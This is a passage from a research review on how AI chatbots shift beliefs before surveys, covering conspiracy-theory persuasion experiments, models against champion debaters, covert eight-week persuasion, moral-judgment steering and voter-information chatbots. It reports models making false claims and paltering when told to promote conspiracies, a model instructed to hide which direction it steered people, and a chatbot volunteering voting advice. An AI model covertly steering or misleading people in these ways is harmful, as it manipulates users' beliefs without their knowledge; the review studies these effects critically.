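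The instruction cut the rise in belief by almost two thirds, from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theory worked about as well as before. Part of the reason is that the model no longer promoted the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was told to, and often ended up arguing against it while going through the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had about 64 percent of its previous effect.

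That remaining effect probably came mostly from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a model can put two true statements side by side to suggest a third that is false. Even before the accuracy instruction, most of what the model told people in favour of their theories was accurate. Belief still rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

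An instruction to be accurate also constrains a model less when the question is about values. Fact-checking classified about 91 percent of the theories in these experiments as false, so an honest account of the evidence counted against them on average. Fact-checking can't show whether the younger patient should get the kidney. The instruction would stop a model from inventing a survival rate for Ana, but it wouldn't determine how much weight survival rates should have relative to a long wait.

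### The advantages that truth did have

Even without an accuracy instruction, truth had some advantages in the first experiment that don't show up in the average changes of 13.6 and 12.1 points. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16 percent moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might be partly true, whereas arguments against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost completely.

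Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points after the second conversation, ending about 6 points below its starting level. This could partly be because the correction came last, and because learning that a model has deceived you gives you a reason to reject its conclusion. But the corrections didn't simply return everyone to their original level of belief. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also received corrections of any false claims the model had made, and their belief stayed lower.

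Arguments against a theory changed what people said they would post more than arguments for it did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After arguments for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 and didn't change significantly with Gemini 3 Pro. Those models had raised private belief about as much as they had lowered it, so people may be more careful about a claim when their name is attached to it.

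If people apply a stricter standard to what they would say in public than to a rating on a slider, an anonymous survey rating given minutes after a conversation may be particularly easy to change. Asking respondents to write down what they would tell a friend, or to defend their answer in public, might give more stable results, but those results might reflect respondents' concern for their reputation more than their beliefs.

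A fourth model in that experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to argue for the conspiracy theory in only about a fifth of conversations and argued against it in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Of its claims in those conversations, 3.6 percent were false, compared with 41 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 82 percent for Grok 4 and 89 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. All four models have newer successors, and these figures are weak evidence about how those behave, but they show that a developer can build a model that is hard to use to promote a conspiracy theory.

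Researchers choosing a model for a survey can't assume that it will argue the side it is assigned, or that a refusal leaves the comparison intact. If they ask GPT-5.2 to argue opposite sides to two groups and both groups change their views in the same way, this doesn't show that people reached the same conclusion by reflecting, because both groups mostly heard the same side. Someone has to read the transcripts, or have them classified, to see which side the model took.

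### Whether lasting change is a sign of reflection

Costello, Pennycook and Rand concluded that participants had seriously considered what the model told them, because the reduction in belief lasted for two months and extended to other theories. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people think about the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to cues such as an emotional appeal or the speaker's identity. Changes made by the central route tend to last longer.

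The experiments with models on both sides weaken this conclusion, but they don't show that false beliefs last as long as corrected ones. For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected people straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how many would still have believed in chemtrails two months later.

These experiments show that the same kind of conversation can move people about as far towards a false belief as away from it. People in both groups may have considered the arguments carefully, but that wasn't enough to protect the group for whom much of the evidence was invented or selected to mislead. Or people in both groups may not have considered the arguments very carefully, and changed their minds because the model produced a lot of material that looked like evidence. In either case, a researcher who sees only a changed rating can't tell whether it is an improvement.

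The wider effects don't settle the matter either. In an exploratory analysis of the first 2026 experiment, belief in other conspiracy theories also rose after the model had argued for one of them. Learning to think more critically might explain why people reject other theories after a debunking, but it doesn't easily explain this rise. A simpler explanation for both effects is that someone who becomes more confident that the government has hidden one thing will probably find it more plausible that it has hidden another, while someone who becomes less confident will probably find it less plausible.

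One-sided persuasion can last too, as with the conversations about Harris and Trump. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model argued for an assigned position on British political issues. One month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained. If steering moves an answer by 10 points, about 4 of those points might remain in a survey the following month, among people who never heard the other side from the model.

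That is much less than remained two months after the conspiracy conversations. Differences in reflection might explain the gap, but so might what people heard afterwards. People hear about immigration and taxes every week, often from those who disagree with the model, while few will hear a new argument for their particular conspiracy theory. The experiments also used different models, questions and participants.

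A better test would give two groups arguments for opposite sides and track their answers over the following weeks. With policy or moral questions, researchers could do this without leaving anyone with a false belief, as long as the arguments were accurate. If the groups' answers moved closer together without returning to where they started, whatever those answers had in common would more likely be the result of reflection than either group's answer on the first day.

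### Models against champion debaters

People who talk to a friend before answering a survey might also change their minds, so it matters whether a model is more persuasive than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the comparison with canvassers and debaters mentioned earlier, gives the most thorough answer. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people whom a model or a human tried to persuade.

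In the first experiment, participants in Britain rated one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100 and then exchanged text messages with their persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers measured each change in rating against a control conversation. To give the humans a fair chance, they tested ordinary online workers as a baseline, the best amateurs from a tournament among 1,154 others, and competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

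The ordinary workers changed opinions by 4.7 points, the best amateurs by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The models changed them by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters. Of people initially opposed to the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more checkable claims, but became only slightly more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

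The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, about 92 seconds and 51 words per reply. Without those limits, it produced 294 words almost instantly.

The slowed-down AI still changed opinions by almost 10 points, about 70 percent of its effect at full speed. A survey designer who limits a chatbot to two or three sentences per message would therefore weaken its influence but not come close to removing it. In the eight-group conspiracy experiment, a concise model also reduced belief.

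Whether a large amount of information helps or harms reflection depends on what people can do with it. Learning more about an issue is a good reason to change one's mind. But at 294 words per message, a conversation with six replies contains over 1,700 words, which would take perhaps seven minutes to read. A respondent in a 14-minute conversation has little time left to consider whether a figure is right or how the other side would respond to it, let alone look it up. Costello and colleagues similarly explain that invented evidence worked as well as real evidence because people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, so anything that looks like a fact can persuade them.

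The models' advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0). This fits the idea that models persuade by telling people things they don't know. Survey researchers are most likely to want a briefing or dialogue for questions that respondents know little about, and a model may have the most influence on those same questions.

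The models also had an advantage when the outcome was a donation rather than an opinion on a scale. In the final experiment, they were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. People who gave money were doing more than trying to please the researcher, but a donation made at the end of a conversation doesn't show that someone will be glad of it a month later.

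### Eight weeks of hidden arguments and one open conversation

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence outside experiments of the large changes in public opinion one might expect if models can do all this, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere could use the technology. Eight days later, a field experiment provided much better evidence on this question.

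In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling the user. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had a single conversation in which the model openly tried to change their minds.

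Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with only two answers, these effects are equivalent to changes of 1 and 21 percentage points. On the kidney statement, with its assumed spread of 25 points, the same effects would move the average answer by less than 1 point after eight weeks of hidden arguments and by 9 points after one open conversation.

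Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into a persuasive conversation. This is a reasonable conclusion about everyday life. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheet help gives it few opportunities to bring up economic policy, and can change the subject at any time. But the third group suggests that the arguments wouldn't be weak if people heard them.

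A dialogue before a survey removes most of the protection that Kalla's users had. The researcher chooses the subject and raises it with everyone, including people who would never have brought it up. Respondents have agreed to take part, often for money, and must finish the conversation to reach the next question. The conversation is entirely about the statement they are about to rate, and they rate it within minutes, before they have talked to anyone else or forgotten the arguments. In all these respects, Ana's ten minutes with a model are much more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of ordinary use.

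Unlike in these experiments, a researcher who wants respondents to reflect won't tell the model to persuade them, so the figure of 0.36 is not a forecast for every dialogue before a survey. A model without an assigned side may move people much less. But the eight-group experiment found that a model that only offered facts could reduce belief in a conspiracy without being told to persuade. If a model leans towards one answer because of how its developer trained it, a survey exposes respondents to that lean while they are paying full attention.

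Researchers could avoid much of this influence by letting people use a chatbot as they normally would for eight weeks before asking them who should get a kidney. That would defeat the purpose, though, because hardly any of them would have discussed that question with the chatbot.

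## Experiments on moral judgments

Most of the theories in the conspiracy experiments were false, so the researchers could usually call a fall in belief an improvement. Survey researchers will rarely have that advantage. Fact-checking can't show whether Ana's answer about the kidney gets better when she lowers it from 70 to 62. The question may still have a right answer, but people who disagree about it have no agreed way of finding it, so a researcher who calls 62 an improvement is taking a side.

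Researchers can also use other, weaker standards. They can check the facts behind a judgment, or whether Ana would say the same about a donated heart. They can compare her answer with the majority's, though the majority's unaided answer is what the conversation was supposed to improve on. Or they can look at how she reached her view. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) notes that many philosophers object to moral deference, such as believing that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or a friend says so. They object even if the belief is correct, because the person hasn't understood why. That standard depends on how people changed their minds, while most experiments mainly show that they changed them.

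### Eight scenarios and a hidden direction

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, through the University of Hong Kong's mailing lists and notice boards. The participants read eight one-sentence scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They rated each scenario from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), chatted with a model for five minutes, and rated it again. In four of the chats, the model discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating, while in the other four it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios a third time.

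The model argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter judgment if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the model chose a direction at random. Only 26 of the 47 participants had scenarios in the stricter condition, so the table gives results for the other two conditions both for those 26 and for all 47.

| Condition | People | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
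|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Lenient | 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Control | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that brief chats can change people's core moral values, and that the effect lasts for two weeks and grows. The evidence for an immediate change is reasonably good, but the evidence for a lasting one is much weaker.

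### Regression to the mean

The model always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift by chance. Suppose someone's ratings of two scenarios drift from 3 to 4 and from 7 to 6 only because their mood has changed. In the persuasion condition, each change counts as a one-point success for the model, while in the control condition the two cancel out and the average stays at 5. The nearly flat control ratings in the table therefore can't rule out regression to the mean.

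Teng and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a supplementary analysis that split the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Immediately after the chat, neither set of controls had changed significantly, while the ratings that the model had tried to change had moved in the intended direction. The difference was clear for the stricter condition (p = 0.008, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone) but only just significant for the lenient one (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean is probably small over five minutes anyway, because people remember the answers they just gave.

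The evidence that the effect lasted two weeks is weaker. By then, the ratings of controls who started above 5 had fallen significantly since their second rating, although nobody had argued for leniency, and the ratings of those who started below 5 had risen a little. Ratings in the lenient condition held steady over the same period, which Teng and colleagues take as evidence that persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean. But those ratings had already fallen after the chat. If the controls' ratings fell later, the two groups moved closer together, as one would expect if some of the model's effect was wearing off. To show a lasting effect, Teng and colleagues would need to compare the change from the first rating to the third with the same change in controls who started on the same side of 5, and they don't report this comparison.

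The claim that the effect grew also depends on effect sizes that appear to be wrong. For the stricter condition, the article gives a Cohen's d of 1.576 after the chat and 2.269 two weeks later. In a before-and-after comparison, Cohen's d is usually the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. With 26 people, a value of 2.269 would give a p-value of less than one in a billion, but the article reports 0.008. The numbers fit if the printed values are the standard deviations. Dividing the average changes by them gives 0.79 after the chat and 0.65 two weeks later. The same calculation for the lenient condition, with all 47 people, gives 0.61 and 0.64. The average ratings did move slightly further between the second and third ratings in both conditions, but the differences weren't significant.

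Another measure combines both directions by expressing each change as a share of the first rating. For the immediate effect on this measure, the article reports t(50) = 3.514 and an effect size of 0.181, which are inconsistent with each other.

d = t / √n = 3.514 / √51 ≈ 0.49

At two weeks, t(44) = 2.081 implies an effect of about 0.31, not the printed 0.413. With both figures corrected, the effect falls from 0.49 to 0.31 instead of rising from 0.181 to 0.413. Regression to the mean still affects the corrected figures, because any drift towards the middle counts as persuasion on this measure but cancels out among the controls.

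### A control chat about dogs and cats

Another limitation is that the control chats were never about the scenario, so the experiment can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of spending five minutes thinking about the teacher and the ruler. A third kind of chat, in which a model discussed the scenario without trying to change the rating, would have helped.

The instructions to the model make this gap more important. They described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and told it to ask people for the reasons behind their rating, then raise considerations on one side, mostly through questions and comparisons. It was to mention foreseeable harm or neglected alternatives to make people stricter, and motives or situational pressure to make them more lenient. It was never to reveal which direction it was steering them. The stated aim was a rating that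 was "more justified and more reflective", though not necessarily very different.

The model chose its points to push participants in an assigned direction, so even thoughtful participants heard mostly one side. They could easily have taken the exchange for a Socratic dialogue, and some of the change in their judgments may well have come from reflection, since they explained their reasons and considered points they had overlooked.

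Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likable and convincing. These ratings are indirect evidence at best, since people can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still like it. It also isn't clear what "convincing" means after a friendly chat about pets.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person in the scenarios deserved, and these results were less consistent. Overall, punishment ratings moved slightly in the model's direction after the chat, but two weeks later they no longer differed from the control condition. Someone who has really come to think that hitting a student is worse might also favour a harsher penalty, but, as the researchers point out, psychologists treat punishment as a separate judgment, and the model was instructed to change only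 the immorality rating.

### Random assignment to a moral theory

Regression to the mean would have been much less of a problem if the model had chosen the direction at random for every scenario. It did so only when the first rating was exactly 5, and the analysis combines those cases with the rest. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned people to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One followed deontological principles, which judge actions by moral rules, and the other followed utilitarian principles, which judge them by their consequences for overall well-being. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so it can't explain a difference between them.

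In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their assigned model, in an average of about two and a half exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater benefit, and in the other half it doesn't. Someone who rejects the harm in both kinds is following a rule, while someone who accepts it only when the benefit is large enough is weighing consequences. The researchers used this difference to calculate separate scores for rule-based and utilitarian thinking, each with a standard deviation of roughly 1.

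| Score and model | Before | After the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score, rule-based model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based score, utilitarian model | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian score, rule-based model | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian score, utilitarian model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay over two weeks as slight. That is fair for the utilitarian score, where the difference between the two groups' changes fell from 1.00 to 0.83. But for the rule-based score it fell from 0.88 to 0.50, a drop of more than 40 percent. The researchers take the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered some of their answers. The study is still much better evidence than the Hong Kong study that a model can influence moral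 judgments for at least two weeks.

How long the effect lasts may also depend on what people hear afterwards. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, found that moral advice shifted choices temporarily, but people often returned towards their initial preferences when they received alternative input. Lyu and colleagues did not have the two groups swap models.

Their second experiment included a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model, so steering and the common part can be calculated for 274 Americans. The average utilitarian score was −0.59 after talking to the rule-based model, 0.62 after talking to the utilitarian model and 0.01 in the control group.

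Steering = (0.62 − (−0.59)) / 2 ≈ 0.61

Common part = (0.62 + (−0.59)) / 2 − 0.01 ≈ 0.01

Steering accounted for almost all of the change in this score. On the rule-based score, steering was about 0.37 and the common part about 0.27. Discussing the dilemmas with either model might have made people more reluctant to cause harm, or the rule-based model might have been more persuasive on that score.

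Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that they had not discussed with the model, including compulsory organ donation and a ban on private gun ownership. The rule-based model increased people's rule-based scores, and people with higher rule-based scores were less willing to support new policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate from these two links that the model reduced agreement with compulsory organ donation, for example, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. This is weaker evidence than the change in scores, because the link between scores and policy support is a correlation that could have other causes. They found no such effect for the utilitarian model. If the estimates are right, a briefing on one moral question could influence answers to others later in the same survey.

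### Advice with and without reasons

Researchers have also studied much shorter interventions, in which people read advice but never talk to a model. These studies usually use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, diverting the trolley kills one person on another track. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge.

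The first such study came soon after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) got the chatbot to argue both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, and found that people's judgments followed the answer they read. Yet 80 percent of participants said they would have judged the same without the advice. Because every answer included an argument, the study couldn't show whether the arguments mattered.

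In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), later published in a journal as *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,269 people advice with or without an ethical justification and attributed it to either a chatbot or a human moral advisor. People didn't follow the advice more readily when it came with a justification, whichever source was named. The researchers suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the problem isn't specific to chatbots, although they make advice much easier to get.

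However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that reasons have no effect. If the groups were equal in size and opinions were close to evenly split, the margin of error for the extra influence of reasons would be about 11 percentage points.

Other studies fit the idea that people use advice to escape a hard choice. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tested 1,814 people in Japan on four kinds of decision, including both trolley dilemmas. People who generally worry about making the wrong decision were more likely to say that the advice had changed their answer, whereas trust in AI made no significant difference. A comparison group of 111 people received no advice. They were evenly split on the switch, and advice moved other participants' answers in both directions. Only 22.5 percent of the comparison group approved of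 pushing the stranger, and advice had no significant effect on that judgment. Advice may have more influence on a close decision, or people may resist arguments against a strong emotional reaction, as Ikeda suggests.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, found no such resistance. They showed 130 people in Japan a ChatGPT argument against their first answer, and 32 percent reversed their judgment on the switch dilemma and 37 percent on the bridge dilemma. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse, and trust in AI again did not predict reversals. But these percentages are hard to interpret, because nobody rated the dilemmas twice without seeing a counterargument. As in the Hong Kong study, the first answer determined which side the argument took. The six-point scale had no midpoint, so moving from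 3 to 4 counted as a reversal. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer and had them read the counterargument aloud, which may have put some pressure on them to reconsider.

### What it means if reasons add nothing

The trolley problem is an unusual dilemma, and most people know the main considerations once they have read it, so Landes and colleagues instead used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In their first experiment, people trusted a human philosopher more than a language model, but advice from either was equally persuasive. In the second, the model's advice was as persuasive after it had given inappropriate, irrelevant answers as after sensible ones. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although patently absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

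People apparently noticed when a reason was terrible, but a good reason didn't help. Landes and colleagues think people check each reply for obvious faults and accept it if it seems good enough, which falls well short of weighing reasons.

If bare advice moves people as much as reasoned advice, the reasons probably do little to change their minds. A model could then lower Ana's answer by recommending the older patient without mentioning survival rates or queues. Even if the transcript were full of good arguments, we would learn little from it about why she changed her mind. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the effect disappeared when the model gave no counterevidence. Perhaps people need evidence to give up a belief about what happened, but only a recommendation to settle a moral question they feel torn about.

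Advice given without reasons might still lead people to reflect. When they read that they should save the five, they may think of the reasons themselves, especially when the reasons are as obvious as in the trolley problem. Their judgment would then come from their own reasoning, but the advice would have determined which reasons came to mind first. With the opposite advice, many of them would have thought of different reasons and reached a different answer.

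A small experiment by Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, points the other way. The researchers had 165 people in Russia judge 18 dilemmas. Some first heard answers from four actors posing as participants (two more actors answered after them), some heard answers from a supposed AI that was really a set of recordings, and a control group heard no answers. The researchers report that the AI was much more influential when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, and about as influential as the actors. In the group with actors, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from what the same people wrote down privately, compared with 2.6 percent or less with the AI.

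But the measure of influence is confusing. Venerina and colleagues say they calculated how far answers were from a baseline derived from the control group, and they interpret a smaller distance as more conformity. The AI and the actors were supposed to contradict the control group's usual answers, so a smaller distance should mean less influence. Unless their description is wrong, the result could be the reverse of what they report.

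Researchers could test whether an AI's arguments affect answers to their own survey questions by adding a group that sees only a one-sentence recommendation, such as "The AI recommends giving the kidney to the younger patient." If that sentence moves answers as far as a ten-minute conversation arguing for the same patient, the researchers would have little reason to credit the arguments. If the conversation moves answers further, the arguments may be the reason, but so may the extra time people spent thinking about the question.

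## Experiments in which models only gave information

Researchers can use a model to inform respondents without letting it argue or recommend anything. The organisers of a deliberative poll send everyone the same briefing, but a chatbot could instead answer each respondent's own questions. One respondent might ask how long a donated kidney usually works, and another might ask how many people die waiting for one.

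### A chatbot next to the question

Researchers have tested chatbots that only give information in voting advice applications, websites that ask users about some 30 political statements and show them which parties they agree with most. Kamoen and Liebrecht (2022), in *I Need a CAVAA*, added a chatbot that answered questions about the statements. Users need this help because they have trouble understanding about one statement in five. For example, many don't know the current tax on fruit when asked whether it should go up, and they tend to guess rather than look it up.

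Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026), in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, tested such a chatbot in three experiments before Dutch and European elections. It used AI only to recognise what people were asking. The researchers had written all the answers, with equal numbers of arguments for and against each statement. In the first experiment, with 93 students, those with the chatbot took a side more often. They gave a neutral answer or skipped the statement 13.6 percent of the time, compared with 18.8 percent for those without it. They also felt they knew more, but did no better on a test of seven facts. In the third experiment, 159 people had either the chatbot or the same information behind ordinary buttons. The two groups rated their versions about equally, but the group with buttons opened the information more often.

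Prepared answers can't cover everything people ask, and the students' chatbot answered only 48 percent of typed questions correctly. A language model can handle far more questions, but it may also offer advice unless restricted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when a voter asked Claude for strategic voting options, Claude told the voter which candidate to choose for mayor. According to Tech Policy Press, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against asking chatbots for voting advice after popular ones recommended two of 15 parties far too often.

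Designers can use retrieval-augmented generation to restrict a model to sources they have checked. A program splits the documents into short passages and indexes them by meaning. When someone asks a question, the program finds the closest passages and passes them to the model, which has instructions to answer from them. If it finds no suitable passage, the chatbot replies that it has no information. This method makes invented facts less likely, although the model can still misread a passage.

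### BallotBot

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) compared a chatbot with the voter guide it drew on. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each to one of three measures on the November ballot: raising the minimum wage to $18 an hour, letting local governments expand rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants received the digital version of the state's official voter guide, which contains an impartial analysis and arguments from both sides. The other half received BallotBot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that answered questions from the guide alone. Both groups therefore had access to the same information, which was necessary to isolate the effect of the chat.

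Participants took a five-question quiz with either the guide or the chatbot, BallotBot, open. On basic questions, which the first pages of the guide answer, both groups got about 82 percent right. On questions that required reading further, guide users got 76 percent right and BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 16 points. BallotBot users also answered almost seven seconds faster per question.

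The quiz partly measured how well people could look things up. Participants pasted in the quiz question in more than a third of their messages to BallotBot. A week later, 1,169 of them took a similar quiz without the guide or the chatbot. The two groups' scores differed by 0.3 points, with an interval of about 3 points either way, so a large lasting advantage is unlikely. Survey respondents answer minutes after a briefing, so they may still have the facts in mind, but their answers a month later would depend on what they remembered.

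Ash and colleagues also found less overconfidence, which they define as being highly certain of a wrong answer. On the harder questions, it fell by about 13 percentage points from 25 percent. Errors fell by almost exactly the same amount, from 24 to 11 percent, while average confidence hardly changed. A simpler reading is that people were as sure of themselves as before but right more often, rather than that they had become better judges of what they knew.

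Some of the quiz answers weren't facts in the ordinary sense, either. One question asked how the minimum wage affects small businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The researchers' correct answer was that it would benefit local economies by boosting spending and job creation, which is what supporters argue. The opponents' argument, that it would hurt small businesses by raising their costs, was one of the wrong options. A chatbot that accurately repeats an official guide can therefore still present one side's claims as knowledge.

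In the part of the experiment closest to a survey briefing, which was separate from the quiz, participants could look for answers to their own questions without being paid for it. At the start, they had written down one to three questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. Guide users spent 25 seconds looking on average, and BallotBot users spent 20 seconds longer. Ash and colleagues see this as a sign of greater engagement, and BallotBot users were also more likely to look up the other ballot measures (about 12 percent, compared with 7 percent). But typing a question and reading the reply takes time, and about 73 percent of each group said they had found their answer.

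In the second wave, participants also explained in writing how they intended to vote, and GPT-4 graded their reasoning from 1 to 10. The average was about 5, and BallotBot users scored 0.17 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who had reopened the guide during the week gave clearly better explanations than guide users who hadn't, while those who had reopened BallotBot scored better on the quiz. Ash and colleagues suggest that chatbots may help voters answer questions about a policy without helping them justify a decision. The evidence for this is thin because participants chose whether to reopen the guide or BallotBot, and the more motivated ones may have reasoned better anyway.

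### What BallotBot did to the vote

After the election, 913 participants reported whether and how they had voted. The table shows the results for those who voted on their assigned measure.

| Measure | Voters | Yes votes, guide | Difference with BallotBot | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 262 | 65.6% | +1.0 points | −10 to +12 |
| Rent control | 218 | 53.3% | +8.6 points | −5 to +22 |
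| Tougher penalties | 240 | 52.7% | +9.0 points | −3 to +21 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Ash and colleagues call them imprecise null effects. The intervals for rent control and penalties are both wide enough to include an effect as large as that of one open attempt at persuasion in Kalla's experiment, which was equivalent to 21 percentage points on a two-answer question. The researchers would have needed roughly 4,300 voters for each measure to estimate a difference to within 3 points. They registered the experiment mainly to study knowledge and the cost of acquiring it, and collected the voting data in addition.

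Combining the three results gives a somewhat more precise test for political lean. If support for the minimum wage and rent control and opposition to tougher penalties count as left-leaning, the weighted average of the three differences is close to zero, with a margin of about 7 points either way. A large and consistent push to the left or right is therefore unlikely, but a push of 5 points could have gone unnoticed, and it would have decided the minimum wage vote, which failed by 51 to 49 percent.

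The comparison also can't show how much the information itself changed people's votes, because both groups had it. If the guide's analysis had persuaded a tenth of each group to oppose rent control, the difference between the groups would still be zero. The experiment tests whether the chatbot affects votes differently from the guide's text.

### Learning where the parties stand

The political scientists Semra Sevi, Donald Green and Yamil Velez ran three experiments with a chatbot that tells people where American parties stand on the issues they care about. Macdonald (2026) reports that almost 2,900 voters under 35 without a party affiliation took part, 2,000 of them in the largest experiment, shortly before the 2024 election. The chatbot drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Participants' knowledge of party positions improved by about 13 percentage points on the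 issues they had named as important, and by about 4 points on other issues.

Party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. The title of the researchers' 2025 preprint, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*, continues with the claim that these tools "do not change party evaluations", though the abstract more cautiously describes weaker effects. Sevi suggests that polarisation may have put young Americans off siding with a party, and expects that a repeat in Canada could turn out differently. She also stresses that the chatbot is designed to be neutral and not to persuade anyone.

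The small effect on preferences fits that description, but it could also be the net result of opposite changes, with some participants discovering that they agreed more with the Democrats and others with the Republicans. A better measure would be whether people's choices matched their own views more closely after they used the tool.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, some of whom used an AI voter guide based on data from the nonpartisan organisation Ballotpedia. Compared with people who used whatever source they preferred, guide users reported a closer match between their policy preferences and their chosen candidates, and less hostility towards the other party. A closer match is a desirable result for a briefing because the standard is the voters' own preferences. But the match can also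 improve if people adopt the policies of a candidate they already like, so researchers would need to know whether the voters' preferences or their choice of candidates had changed.

### Chatbots and search engines

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with internet search, which respondents could use instead. In the study, 1,147 people in Britain researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a search engine or one of three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral. The other two topics served as a comparison. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after the research.

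Researching the statements with either tool increased belief in the true ones relative to the false ones by about the same amount. In the units of the statistical model, the improvement was 0.26 and the difference between the tools was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Before the experiment, the researchers had defined a range of differences too small to matter. The interval covers that whole range and extends beyond it, so the experiment can't rule out a difference large enough to matter. At the top of the interval, the difference would be half the size of the improvement. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for users of the other tool.

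Researching the topics also changed people's opinions. They came to agree more with progressive statements on the topics they had looked into and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 in the same units. Again there was almost no difference between chatbots and search engines (0.02), though the interval from −0.12 to 0.16 doesn't rule out a sizeable one. Nobody had asked the models to argue for anything, and a survey designer might have called this a neutral briefing. The facts may have favoured the progressive statements, in which case we would expect people who weigh evidence to shift this way. Or the models and the search results may share a slant, since models learn from the same kinds of web pages that search engines find. The similar shifts make it unlikely that a quirk of one model was responsible, but they aren't enough to tell which of these two explanations is right.

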